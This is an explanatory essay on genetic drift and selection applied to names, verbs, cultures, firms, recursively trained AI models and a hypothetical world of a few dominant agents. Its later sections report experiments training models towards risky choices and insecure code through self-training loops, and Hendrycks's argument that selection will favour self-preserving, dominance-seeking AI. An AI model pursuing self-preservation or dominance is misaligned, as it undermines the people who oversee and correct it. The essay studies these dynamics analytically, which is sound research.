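With u = 10⁻⁶ and d = s = 0.01, a population of 10,000 takes about 50 million generations to cross the fitness valley. A population of 100 takes only about five million generations, because drift can fix the first mutation. A population of a million takes about 500,000 generations, because it produces many more double mutants. In this example, the population of 100 crosses faster than populations between a few hundred and about 100,000, but slower than larger ones. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) found that small and large populations of digital organisms also evolved complexity by different routes.

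## Does drift limit selection among cultures and organisations?

Drift can outweigh selection on small cultural differences, such as the choice between two past-tense forms of a verb. For whole societies and firms, poor inheritance of traits and too few generations probably limit selection more than drift does.

### What the theory needs

The mathematics of drift requires countable units, copies that resemble their originals, and originals that differ in how many copies they leave. The units need not be genes. Among cultural variants, selection occurs when a variant's features affect how often people copy it, and otherwise there is only drift.

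First names meet these conditions well. Registries count them, parents copy them almost perfectly, and some become far more common than others. A norm such as thrift is harder to count, and it may change a little each time someone learns it. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, report Richard Lewontin's objection that cultural evolutionists can't even agree on how to define what they study. Lansing and Cox think that the Darwinian model suits some cultural data, including names, but that researchers must check each case.

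Words are easy to count but have no clear parents or generations, so researchers create artificial generations by pooling all the text from a period, such as a decade (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018, *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*). In principle, the length of a generation doesn't affect N·s, the product that determines how well selection works. A longer generation raises the estimate of s and lowers the estimate of N in the same proportion (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023, *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*).

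Culture also changes in ways that the Wright-Fisher model leaves out. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, point out that a pupil can change a teacher's mind, and that people may invent new variants more often than births and deaths occur. Copying errors can also have a direction, which is the cultural counterpart of mutation bias. People can't see differences in size of less than about 3 per cent, so copying errors tend to be proportional to the size of the object. A copy that is 3 per cent too large, followed by one that is 3 per cent too small, ends up slightly smaller than the original (1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991). Over many copies the typical object shrinks, even though nobody prefers small ones.

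### Names, pots and patents

In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) compared three kinds of cultural data with a model of random copying. This is the Wright-Fisher model with a probability μ that an individual invents a new variant instead of copying. In simulations that counted every variant over 1,000 generations, the share of variants with v copies was roughly proportional to 1/v^α, so most variants were rare and a few were very common. The exponent α rose slowly with Nμ.

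American first names fit this pattern. In a sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 census, α was 1.93 for women's names and 1.73 for men's. The sample had 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's, a ratio of 3.5. If this is also the ratio of the two values of Nμ, the model predicts that α will be 0.13 higher for women. The difference was 0.20 in the census and 0.14 in separate data on babies' names by decade.

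The other data fit less well. For decorated pots from four Neolithic sites along a German river, the model predicted that α would fall from 1.08 at the site with the most pots to 0.91 at the site with the fewest. The measured α was between 1.08 and 1.12 at all four. Bentley and colleagues concluded that the potters copied each other across sites and so formed a single population, which is plausible but was not the original prediction. For citations between patents, α was about 3 or higher, and matching even the lowest value would take an Nμ of about 1.4 million. They suggested that patent-office rules on citation distort the pattern.

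More generally, other processes can produce the same distribution. Billiard and Alvergne describe later studies of change over time, which found that the names and dog breeds that become popular fastest also fall out of favour fastest, a pattern random copying does not predict. Other researchers rejected neutrality for pottery from the same German valley, and one analysis found signs that later potters preferred rare motifs.

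Parents could choose names carefully even if the data fit random copying well. As Lansing and Cox explain, a good fit would mean that the parents' reasons, taken together, do not consistently favour particular names. Bentley and colleagues stress that neutrality applies only to the variants already in use, so a new name that sounded like an insult could still face strong selection.

Papal names are an unusual test, because each choice is deliberate and the record covers about 2,000 years. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, compared the 265 papal names with a model in which each new pope either invents a name or copies one in proportion to its past uses. They repeated the test after each pope from the 44th onwards. The names fitted random copying at 83 of these 222 points. At the other 139, common names were more common than the model allows, which suggests conformity.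 Each test reuses nearly all the data of the one before, so the 222 results are not independent.

A mild preference for common names fits the later record better, but the direction of the bias has changed over time. Between 1046 and 1144, 13 of 17 popes were the second of their name, which suggests that popes of that period preferred names with few previous uses. The rate at which popes chose new names also changed. Under the model, the next pope has an estimated 13 per cent chance of choosing a new name, but no pope chose one between 914 and 1978. At that rate, the probability of even 50 elections in a row without a new name would be about one in a thousand, and there were many more than 50. The main test does not detect this change because it takes the number of different names as given.

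### Verbs and negation in English

In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) tracked 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as *sneaked* and *snuck*, through a collection of American texts dating from 1810 to 2009. Their test divides each change in a form's share by the amount typical of drift over that interval. If only drift is acting, the results should average zero. A consistent change in one direction indicates selection.

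The test found selection on six verbs. *Lit*, *woke*, *snuck* and *dove* were replacing regular forms, while *weaved* and *smelled* were replacing irregular ones. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, 36 tests would produce about two false positives, so perhaps a third of the six results are wrong. For the other 30 verbs, drift was enough to explain the changes. Newberry and colleagues estimated N·|s| at about 31 for *lit* and 1.7 for *knit*. Selection for *knit* may be real, perhaps because it rhymes with *hit* and *split*, but the estimate is too close to the threshold to distinguish selection from chance.

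They also found that drift is stronger for rare verbs. This offers a new explanation for why rare words change faster than common ones. Linguists had attributed the difference to stronger selection against new forms of common words.

The results for grammar were mixed. Drift could not explain how English negation changed from *Ic ne secge* to *I ne seye not* and then to *I say not*, or how *do* spread in negative statements and commands, as in *You do not say*. But the test did not rule out drift for *do* in questions, where it had spread first. Newberry and colleagues suggest that *do* became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. This is possible, but failing to rule out drift is weak evidence that drift was the cause.

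Karjus and colleagues repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of dividing the texts into periods. Most divisions again showed selection in three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. Only *light*, *smell*, *sneak* and *wake* showed selection under most divisions, while about ten verbs never came close to showing it.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues used a more accurate approximation of the Wright-Fisher model and found ten verbs probably under selection. Only *light*, *wake* and *smell* were also among the original six. The ten included *burn* and *spill*, whose changes Newberry and colleagues had thought drift could explain. The method also recovered the dates of Spanish spelling reforms with good accuracy, which suggests it can detect selection where the cause is known. For most of the verbs, it still could not rule out drift. Some of this apparent drift may be sampling error, because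 the method treats all irregular fluctuation in the texts as drift.

The conclusion that many small changes in English are hard to distinguish from drift has therefore held up better than the list of verbs under selection.

### Cultural effective population size

Guerrero Montero and colleagues estimated values of N from about 80 to 22,500 for these verbs. Each value depends on the number of speakers, but also on how often people use the verb, how long they remember what they hear, and who talks to whom, so it is not a count of speakers.

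*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) adapts the formula Ne ≈ N/V to culture by making V the variance in how many learners copy each person. If everyone learns from one of R role models, picked at random each generation, Ne equals R. A thousand people who learn a custom from ten role models have an Ne of 10, so chance would outweigh any advantage below about 10 per cent. This holds only if learners choose their role models for reasons unrelated to the custom, because choosing them for how well the custom works is a form of selection.

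Social networks change Ne by changing who gets copied. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, Ne was below the head count in networks with a few very well-connected people and above it in networks of tight local clusters, because influence was more evenly spread in the clustered networks. Each trait has its own Ne, since people may learn songs from their friends and medicine from a few specialists.

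Geneticists estimate effective population size (Ne) from genetic diversity, but estimating it from cultural diversity is riskier. When learners strongly preferred rare variants, Ne was lower than under random copying, but diversity was higher. A little migration between two groups also raised diversity without changing Ne.

Cultural Ne can mislead even in a simple case, because the supply of new ideas depends on the number of people, not on Ne. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 people ten generations ago, and calculate an Ne of about 92. With an innovation rate of 0.1, meaning each person has a one in ten chance of inventing something new, they expect 41 variants of a trait. But at that rate, 1,000 people would produce about 100 new variants every generation.

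### Tasmania and the loss of skills

The best-known claim that small populations lose culture concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Bone tools became rarer in the archaeological record from about 8,000 years ago and later vanished.

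Henrich explains the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is z. Most fall short, and their most likely result is z − α, where α is larger for harder skills. Results vary by an amount β and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a few people do better than the person they copied. The best of the N attempts has an expected skill of z − α + β(ln N + 0.58). Since everyone in the next generation copies that person, skill changes in each generation by

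β(ln N + 0.58) − α

Skill therefore improves when N is above e^(α/β − 0.58) and declines when N is below it. This critical size is about 80 people for a skill with α/β = 5 and about 1,700 for one with α/β = 8. If isolation reduced a group of learners from 5,000 to 1,000, the easier skill would keep improving while the harder one decayed.

This mechanism is different from the drift barrier. Selection still works in Henrich's model, because everyone identifies and copies the best performer, however small that person's lead. Skills decline because copying usually makes them worse, and a small group produces too few chance improvements to compensate. Henrich calls the number of people who learn from each other the effective population size, but this is not Ne as geneticists define it. When everyone copies one person, Deffner and colleagues' measure gives an Ne of 1, whatever the island's population.

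The model's predictions depend heavily on its assumptions. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the effect of population size comes from assuming a Gumbel distribution and learners who strongly favour the most skilled. Increasing the number of learners from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected best attempt by about 3.6 standard deviations with a Gumbel distribution, but by only 1.3 with a normal one. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size also matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

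Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites small populations that maintain highly complex technologies.

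*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes. Flight distance improved over successive groups of participants when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when each could learn from two or four, perhaps because those participants had too much to remember. The result is weak evidence about how a population of a thousand differs from one of ten thousand. The paper also cites a review of the archaeology which argues that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including canoes. If that is right, the losses were the reverse of what Henrich's model predicts.

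### Hanson's argument about merging cultures

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that selection among whole cultures has nearly stopped. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful norms, and neighbouring cultures replaced them. These cultures have since merged, first into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture led by a global elite. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth, while activists change norms quickly for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson expects norms to become steadily less adaptive and gives falling fertility as his main example. He excludes technology and business practices, which individuals can easily vary and test.

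Part of this argument matches the theory of drift. If cultures are the individuals, a fall from 200,000 cultures to 200 raises 1/N from 0.000005 to 0.005, so selection among them can no longer act on small differences. But Hanson's other two points, fewer deaths and faster internal change, matter more and do not depend on sampling. Suppose a culture lasts 500 years on average before another replaces it, and has an even chance of losing any given norm every 50 years. Only about one in a thousand would keep the norm for 500 years, so selection would have almost nothing to act on, even with a million cultures. In genetic terms, the mutation rate is too high for the strength of selection.

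Hanson uses "drift" for both random change and a predictable return to human nature. He suggests, for example, that people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less war, religion and fertility. Most of his examples seem to be of this second kind, which is directed, like the effect of mutation bias on a trait after selection relaxes. In principle, the two are easy to distinguish, because random change would make separate cultures diverge, while a return to human nature would move them all in the same direction. But if the world now has only one culture, there is only one path to observe, and chance could have produced its direction.

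*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. Hanson expects fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. The post objects that this would be selection working normally. Hanson replied that people who value their present culture have reason to prevent its replacement, and that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage.

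His forecast also implies that selection on fertility is still very strong. A group that doubles every twenty years would grow about 32,000-fold in three centuries, an advantage far above any drift threshold. The forecast assumes that the group's norms survive that long. One commenter on the post doubted this and suggested that liberal groups would split off as the Amish grew.

### Do corporations evolve?

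Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that competition between firms is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He starts from a simple form of the Price equation:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

This holds only if offspring inherit the trait. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be in two companies at once. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations. Cells copy DNA so accurately that selection can build on earlier results for millions of generations.

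Corporations have also had little time for selection to act. Yudkowsky notes that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and he estimates that corporations have had at most ten. If half of all firms failed in each generation, ten generations of selection could at best pick out one design in 1,024. He concludes that people design the complex features of firms, while bankruptcy only removes some of the bad designs.

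The best reply is that selection can act on practices rather than whole firms. An accounting method or a way of running a warehouse can spread between firms that never have offspring. Written manuals and software preserve such practices much better than a spin-off preserves its founder's character, and managers can copy a competitor many times within a firm's life. Even inaccurate copying can be enough. Henrich's model, which uses a fuller version of the Price equation with a second term for errors and learning, produces steady improvement from poor copies as long as there are enough learners and they choose good examples.

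This reply makes it plausible that business practices evolve cumulatively, and it fits Hanson's view that they still adapt well. It does not show that corporations themselves evolve, and Yudkowsky could answer that intelligent managers, rather than blind selection, cause most of the adaptation.

Drift matters more when practices are the unit of selection. If a thousand firms copy three prominent ones without knowing which of their practices made them successful, Ne is about 3. A practice that raises profits by 1 per cent would spread or vanish mostly by chance, and useless practices would spread with the useful ones, much as neutral alleles hitchhike with beneficial mutations.

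## Does genetic drift occur in successive generations of AI models?

Drift occurs when each AI model trains on a limited sample of its predecessor's output. Rare words, facts and styles disappear by chance, as rare alleles do in a small population. In this comparison, the pieces of training data correspond to individuals, not the models. Much of the change that researchers have measured, however, has a consistent direction, which drift alone would not produce.

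Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which a detector flagged 74 per cent of 900,000 English web pages, first found in April 2025, as containing some AI-generated text. Developers also deliberately train models on such text, which is known as synthetic data. If repeated training on it makes a model's output much narrower or worse, researchers call the result model collapse.

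### Training data as a population

The simplest language model ignores context and only records how often each word occurs in its training text. If it writes a new text of M words, drawing each at random according to those frequencies, and a second model learns from that text, the process is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. Each occurrence of a word is an individual, each distinct word is an allele, and M is the population size.

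Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves this and extends it to cases where some of the old text remains. If a new batch of M words replaces a fraction α of the text, the expected frequency of a word with frequency p stays the same, and the variance of its new frequency is α²p(1 − p)/M. Replacing a quarter of the text therefore adds a sixteenth as much variance as replacing all of it with a batch of the same size.

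The chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words is (1 − p)^M. If the original text and the new batch each contain 100,000 words, this is about 37 per cent for a word that occurs once in the original, the same as the chance that an individual leaves no offspring in a large Wright-Fisher population. For a word that occurs ten times, it is about 1 in 20,000. If the batch replaces the whole text, a model that gives unseen words zero probability can never produce a missing word again.

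Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After 12 generations of replacing all the text, 41 to 47 per cent of the distinct words remained, but only 17 to 21 per cent of the distinct three-word sequences did. A model that has lost a sequence predicts from fewer words, so its prose becomes more generic. When each generation replaced only a quarter of the text, more than 80 per cent of the vocabulary remained.

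In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) calculated how soon repeated resampling first eliminates an item. An item that starts with k copies disappears within t generations with probability of about e^(−2k/t). A single copy therefore has a 2 per cent chance of surviving a hundred generations, as Fisher found in 1922. They tested the theory on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences of 30 possible states and then retrained repeatedly on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. Over 100 repeats, the first loss of a state occurred after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula. The expected time is proportional to the number of samples, so with ten times as many samples the first loss would take ten times as long.

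Drift should therefore have little effect on anything common in a large training set. In a set of a billion independent examples, drift would typically change the frequency of a behaviour that appears in half of them by less than 0.002 percentage points per generation. A filter that favoured the behaviour by even a tenth of a per cent would change its frequency far more than drift would. But a behaviour that appears in only three of the billion examples has a 5 per cent chance of vanishing in one generation.

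### How trained networks depart from the theory

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability, and assumes that a child model learns the item frequencies in n samples of its parent's output. Diversity then falls by a fraction 1/n per generation, as heterozygosity does under genetic drift. Gilestro compares this prediction with real neural networks, which do not copy frequencies exactly.

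Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than pure drift predicts. However, they also kept producing items that did not belong. An image generator gave extra weight to the most common items, so it lost diversity faster than drift predicts. Gilestro reproduced both patterns by adding a single adjustable bias to the Wright-Fisher model.

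An image generator learned to draw the ten handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, making thirty kinds of image. Each new copy of the network trained only on images generated by the previous copy. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had collapsed to one blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds remained.

Faulty sampling can also look like rapid drift. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one such case to the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. When they gave a widely used text-generation program a single seed for a batch of requests, every request received the same sequence of random draws. Reusing the seed in the next generation repeated those draws, which favoured the same words again. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the share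 of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 99 per cent.

The fast collapse was not ordinary drift, because the Wright-Fisher model assumes independent draws. When Liu and Han used independent seeds, five of the eight models they tested changed slowly, which is consistent with drift. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their word sequences remained varied. Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so some published examples may overstate how fast drift acts.

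### Why the number of real samples matters

Adding real data to each generation has the same effect as immigration from a large, unchanging population. In Gilestro's inheritance model, the diversity that survives depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set, as long as they are a small minority.

To see why, take two items from a model's training data and trace them back through the generations. With n inherited samples and m real ones per generation, the chance that the two came from the same sample in the previous generation is about 1/n. The chance that at least one came from new real data is about 2m/n. If they reach a common source first, they are identical. If one reaches real data first, they differ as often as two real samples do. The share of the original diversity that survives is therefore

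(2m/n) / (2m/n + 1/n) = 2m/(2m + 1)

The training set size n cancels because a larger training set slows drift and dilutes the real data by the same factor. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, whether the training set has two hundred samples or two million. Similarly, a rule of thumb in conservation recommends one migrant per generation between isolated populations.

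Ten samples would not protect rare knowledge, because this measure of diversity depends mostly on common items. An item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, and it can still be lost when the next model trains. Gilestro concludes that the amount of real data needed depends on the rarest item a developer wants to keep. Choosing that data by topic also helps. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic saved about half of its rare items, while spreading it over all ten saved 7 per cent.

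An experiment on a language model supports the emphasis on the number of real examples, but not the claim that their share is irrelevant. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples and measured how well it predicted real text. The number of real examples accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in performance and their share for 34 per cent; both effects were statistically significant. Once there were more than about a thousand real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. The experiment used a single round of training and measured prediction rather than diversity, so it tests Gilestro's rule only indirectly.

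Kazdan and colleagues also found that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced all earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data. Riis's variance formula suggests why. Suppose each generation adds a batch as large as the original real data set. When added, the first batch makes up half of the total, the second a third and the third a quarter. The variance each batch adds is proportional to the square of its share, giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These squares sum to about 0.64 over endless generations, compared with 1 for a single generation that replaces all the data, so accumulation causes less drift in total than one full replacement.

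### Biases and filters

When separate runs all change in the same way, the cause is something other than drift. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. The results depended most on a setting that controls how closely each picture follows its text prompt. Low values made the pictures blurrier each time, while high values produced saturated colours and repetitive patterns. They explain this with a model in which the setting acts like selection, removing one end of the range of pictures and so shifting the average. Accumulating data, which limits drift but does not remove a bias, did not stop the pictures from deteriorating.

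Language models can show a similar bias. In their experiment on dominant suppliers, Liu and Han had eight models write texts for a shared pool and then trained each model on the pool, for five generations. When all eight contributed equally, common words such as *the* and *of* fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. All eight models changed in nearly the same direction, and so did the models in a second run with different random seeds. A setting that penalised repeated words caused the decline. Without it, the rate rose. In genetic terms, these changes are closer to the effect of mutation bias than to drift, although Liu and Han call them drift.

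Selection enters when people or programs decide which outputs later models will learn from. Riis studies models that look several words ahead as they write. If everything they write enters the public record, the text settles into a state where short-range word patterns explain everything and looking ahead brings no benefit. If a filter selects for correctness, quality or novelty in a way that requires longer-range structure, that structure can persist. Riis proves the second result only for certain filters that respond gradually to quality and does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

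Filtering can also reduce diversity. In Riis's experiment with Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter removed words that would soon have led the model into sequences it had never seen. This preserved more of the context the model needed for prediction but made the text more repetitive.

### Values in a self-training loop

*Value Dynamics*, a 2026 project posted on the forum LessWrong, applied these ideas to values. The author trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters either to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The author then measured the value again with new prompts.

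Selection caused much of the change. By the same reasoning as the Price equation, the judge should shift the average of the kept answers by the spread of the value among the answers times the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences. First-round measurements of both quantities predicted each run's endpoint with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for a prediction of no change.

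In one set of runs that differed only by random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others, so chance also affected the outcome. The author attributes this to feedback. The judge's preferences depend on the answers available, and training changes those answers, so a small early difference can alter the direction of later selection. Under neutral drift, by contrast, a chance rise does not make another rise more likely. Runs with a judge that chose at random would better test how far drift alone can move a value.

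Two experiments, each run once, suggest ways to intervene. In one, the answers had become too similar for selection to act on, and adding answers from the original model allowed the value to change again. In the other, the value had climbed near the top of the scale, and replacing the judge with one that always preferred less risk reversed the climb.

The five-week project covered only two model families and short loops. It measured only risk preference and how insecure the models' answers were to three questions about their own coding habits, so it did not test whether they wrote safer or less safe code.

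### What counts as the population of models?

Models can also be treated as the individuals in a population, since developers often make new models by adapting existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and traced family trees using the parent models that developers had listed.

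A few parent models have a very large share of the offspring. The data include about 191,000 links between a parent and a fine-tuned model, meaning one that a developer adapted by further training. About 120 million pairs of these fine-tuned models share a parent. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 150 chance of being siblings, which corresponds to an effective population size of about 150. This figure is rough because it pools several generations. It also measures drift only if developers choose parents for reasons unrelated to the trait being studied, and they probably choose many of them for quality.

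The traits that Laufer and colleagues followed did not change at random. Sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because developers tended to make similar changes. Licences usually became more permissive, language support narrowed towards English, and documentation became shorter. These traits come from the models' web pages and documentation, so they do not show whether the models' values or abilities drifted.

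The number of models is also distinct from the number of samples each one learns from. In Liu and Han's experiment, the shared pool always held 2,100 texts, while one model's share of it varied from an eighth to nine-tenths. At the highest share, the whole group changed more slowly than with equal shares and ended about two and a half generations behind. Even then, the other models became no more similar to the dominant one. Every model restarted from its original parameters in each generation, so the dominant model's influence could not build up inside the others. Liu and Han contrast this with a study by Hodel and West in which each model trained only on its own part of a fixed body of text. In that study, dividing the text among fewer models made collapse faster.

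These experiments provide little evidence about competition between agents. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose how many models to train and what each would learn from, and no model gained resources or left more successors by outperforming another. They therefore can't show how small a difference in values must be before competition between a few powerful AI systems stops acting on it.

Gilestro included competition between language models in a population of three lineages that learned six skills over six generations. After each generation, a copy of the best-scoring lineage replaced the worst. This raised average scores early on but made almost no difference to the final scores, probably because every lineage eventually learned every skill. Gilestro also chose the test that decided which lineage survived. In a separate simulation, Gilestro scored 60 agents on agreement with each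 other instead of on correct answers, and selection led them to a confident but wrong consensus.

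## Would a future with few dominant agents make value differences selectively neutral?

Suppose five states, firms or AI systems controlled nearly all resources. If they replaced one another entirely, and mostly by luck, selection among them could not act on small differences in their values. If they mainly grew and shrank instead, selection could still act on small differences, though often slowly. If nothing could replace them, neither selection nor drift would change which values prevailed.

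### Counting agents as individuals

In the case for neutrality, each dominant agent counts as an individual and its values as an inherited trait. An agent's values are the ends it pursues, such as profit, national glory or the welfare of animals. Occasionally an agent falls, through bankruptcy, conquest or shutdown, and a successor with a survivor's values takes over its resources. Let s be the fraction by which a value raises an agent's chance of supplying that successor.

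With only five agents, Ne is normally five or less, so even a 20 per cent advantage is close to the neutral threshold of 1/Ne. Unequal shares of resources raise the threshold further. If one agent has 60 per cent of resources and the other four have 10 per cent each, Ne is 2.5 and the threshold is 40 per cent.

The Moran model, which is exact for any number of agents, gives these chances that a value eventually spreads to all of them:

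| Who holds the value at the start | Advantage | Five agents | A thousand agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 20% | 0.1% |
| One agent | 10% | 24% | 9.1% |
| Two-fifths of the agents | None | 40% | 40% |
| Two-fifths of the agents | 1% | 40.6% | 98% |
| Two-fifths of the agents | 10% | 46% | Almost 100% |

The last three rows are probably more relevant, because several powerful agents might share a value from the outset, whereas a new mutation starts in one individual. A 1 per cent advantage almost guarantees success for a value held by two-fifths of a thousand agents, but it hardly changes the odds for a value held by two of five agents. A value held by only one of five agents would need an advantage of about 55 per cent to double its chance of taking over.

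*Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities* (2025) gives about 1/(Ne·|s|) as the frequency below which chance dominates a variant's fate. For a value with a 10 per cent advantage, this threshold is 1 per cent when Ne is 1,000 and 200 per cent when Ne is five. Since no more than 100 per cent of agents can hold a value, chance dominates that value's fate at every frequency when Ne is five.

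These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured s for the values of states or AI systems, and the Moran model may not correctly describe how such agents compete.

### Agents that grow instead of reproducing

Drift in the Moran model comes from the random replacement of whole individuals. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues list several kinds of chance event that geneticists call drift: random births and deaths, the founding of a population by a few pioneers, and catastrophes that reduce its size. A state's defeat in a war for reasons unrelated to its values fits this list well, but a 2 per cent fall in its economy after a bad harvest doesn't, because the state survives with its values intact and may recover the next year.

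Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), class empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution for a similar reason. Some grow more than others because of their characteristics, but they have no clearly defined moments of reproduction. The approach comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree.

To see what growth does to the argument, compare two agents with different values and follow the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. Suppose one agent's values make it grow faster by δ a year, while luck typically changes the log ratio by σ a year, independently of the year before. After t years the advantage has added δt and luck has typically added or removed σ√t. The two are equal when

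t = (σ/δ)²

If σ is, for example, 5 per cent, a growth advantage of 0.1 per cent a year outweighs luck after about 2,500 years, and an advantage of 1 per cent a year does so after about 25 years.

Large agents may have less volatile growth because small shocks to their parts average out. If an agent consists of a hundred equal units with independent shocks, its volatility is a tenth of each unit's. Reducing σ tenfold shortens the time a hundredfold, so the 0.1 per cent advantage would need 25 years instead of 2,500. Shocks that strike a whole agent, such as a reckless new leader, don't average out. Shocks that strike all agents equally, such as a global recession, don't affect the ratio.

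The number of agents still matters. If 500 agents hold one value and another 500 of the same size hold a different one, good and bad luck largely cancel out within each group. With the original volatility, the 0.1 per cent advantage would then outweigh luck after only five years. Having few agents therefore makes selection much slower but does not stop it.

Luck can become final if a large agent absorbs a small one. Suppose two agents start equal and one absorbs the other when it is ten times as large. The faster-growing agent wins with probability

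1 / (1 + e^(−2δL/σ²)), where L = ln 10

With δ = 0.1 per cent and σ = 5 per cent, the faster-growing agent wins 86 per cent of the time, after about 1,700 years on average. With σ = 20 per cent, it wins only 53 per cent of the time. A tiny yearly advantage can decide a contest between just two agents because it has centuries to accumulate before either is absorbed. The case for neutrality is strongest when agents often fall suddenly, before differences in growth can build up.

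### Copies inside an agent

An AI system might run as millions of copies, and a large state has millions of citizens and thousands of offices. If these units differ in their values, pass those values on and spread at different rates, selection can act within an agent even when there are few agents.

Suppose an agent is made up of a million units that mix freely, and a value makes a unit 0.01 per cent more likely to produce a copy. By Kimura's formula, that value is about 200 times as likely as a neutral one to take over the agent. The same advantage would make practically no difference in competition between five whole agents.

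Selection among the units within an agent could also be much faster than selection among agents. A value with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the units to 99 per cent. If units were replaced weekly, that would take about 18 years, perhaps less than the time between the fall of one dominant agent and the next. The values that spread best inside an agent do not necessarily help it compete with other agents. For example, a department that puts its own budget first may grow at the expense of the state it belongs to.

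All of this requires variation among the units, which AI systems might lack. Boudry and Friederich note that evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, and that it is unclear where variation among AI systems would come from. It could come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. A million exact copies of one program have the same values, so there are no differences for selection to act on. The copies would vary a lot if they learned from experience and later copies inherited what they learned.

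Counting agents is also harder for AI than for animals. In a December 2025 workshop talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that AI agents might merge and pursue a joint goal instead of trading. Merged systems might then count as one agent when competing with outsiders but as many when selection acts among their parts, so a single Ne could not describe both cases.

### Who controls reproduction?

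The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to make advanced AI systems selfish. As Boudry and Friederich recount, he starts from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three. He expects selection to favour systems that preserve themselves and seek dominance, as it often does among animals.

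Lewontin's conditions are enough for selection to occur, but not for it to outweigh drift. Among five agents that meet all three conditions, a 10 per cent advantage could still barely affect which one takes over. Faster copying would not change this, because it speeds up selection and drift equally. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing for a large population of competing AI systems, or for the many copies inside one agent, than for a handful of rival agents.

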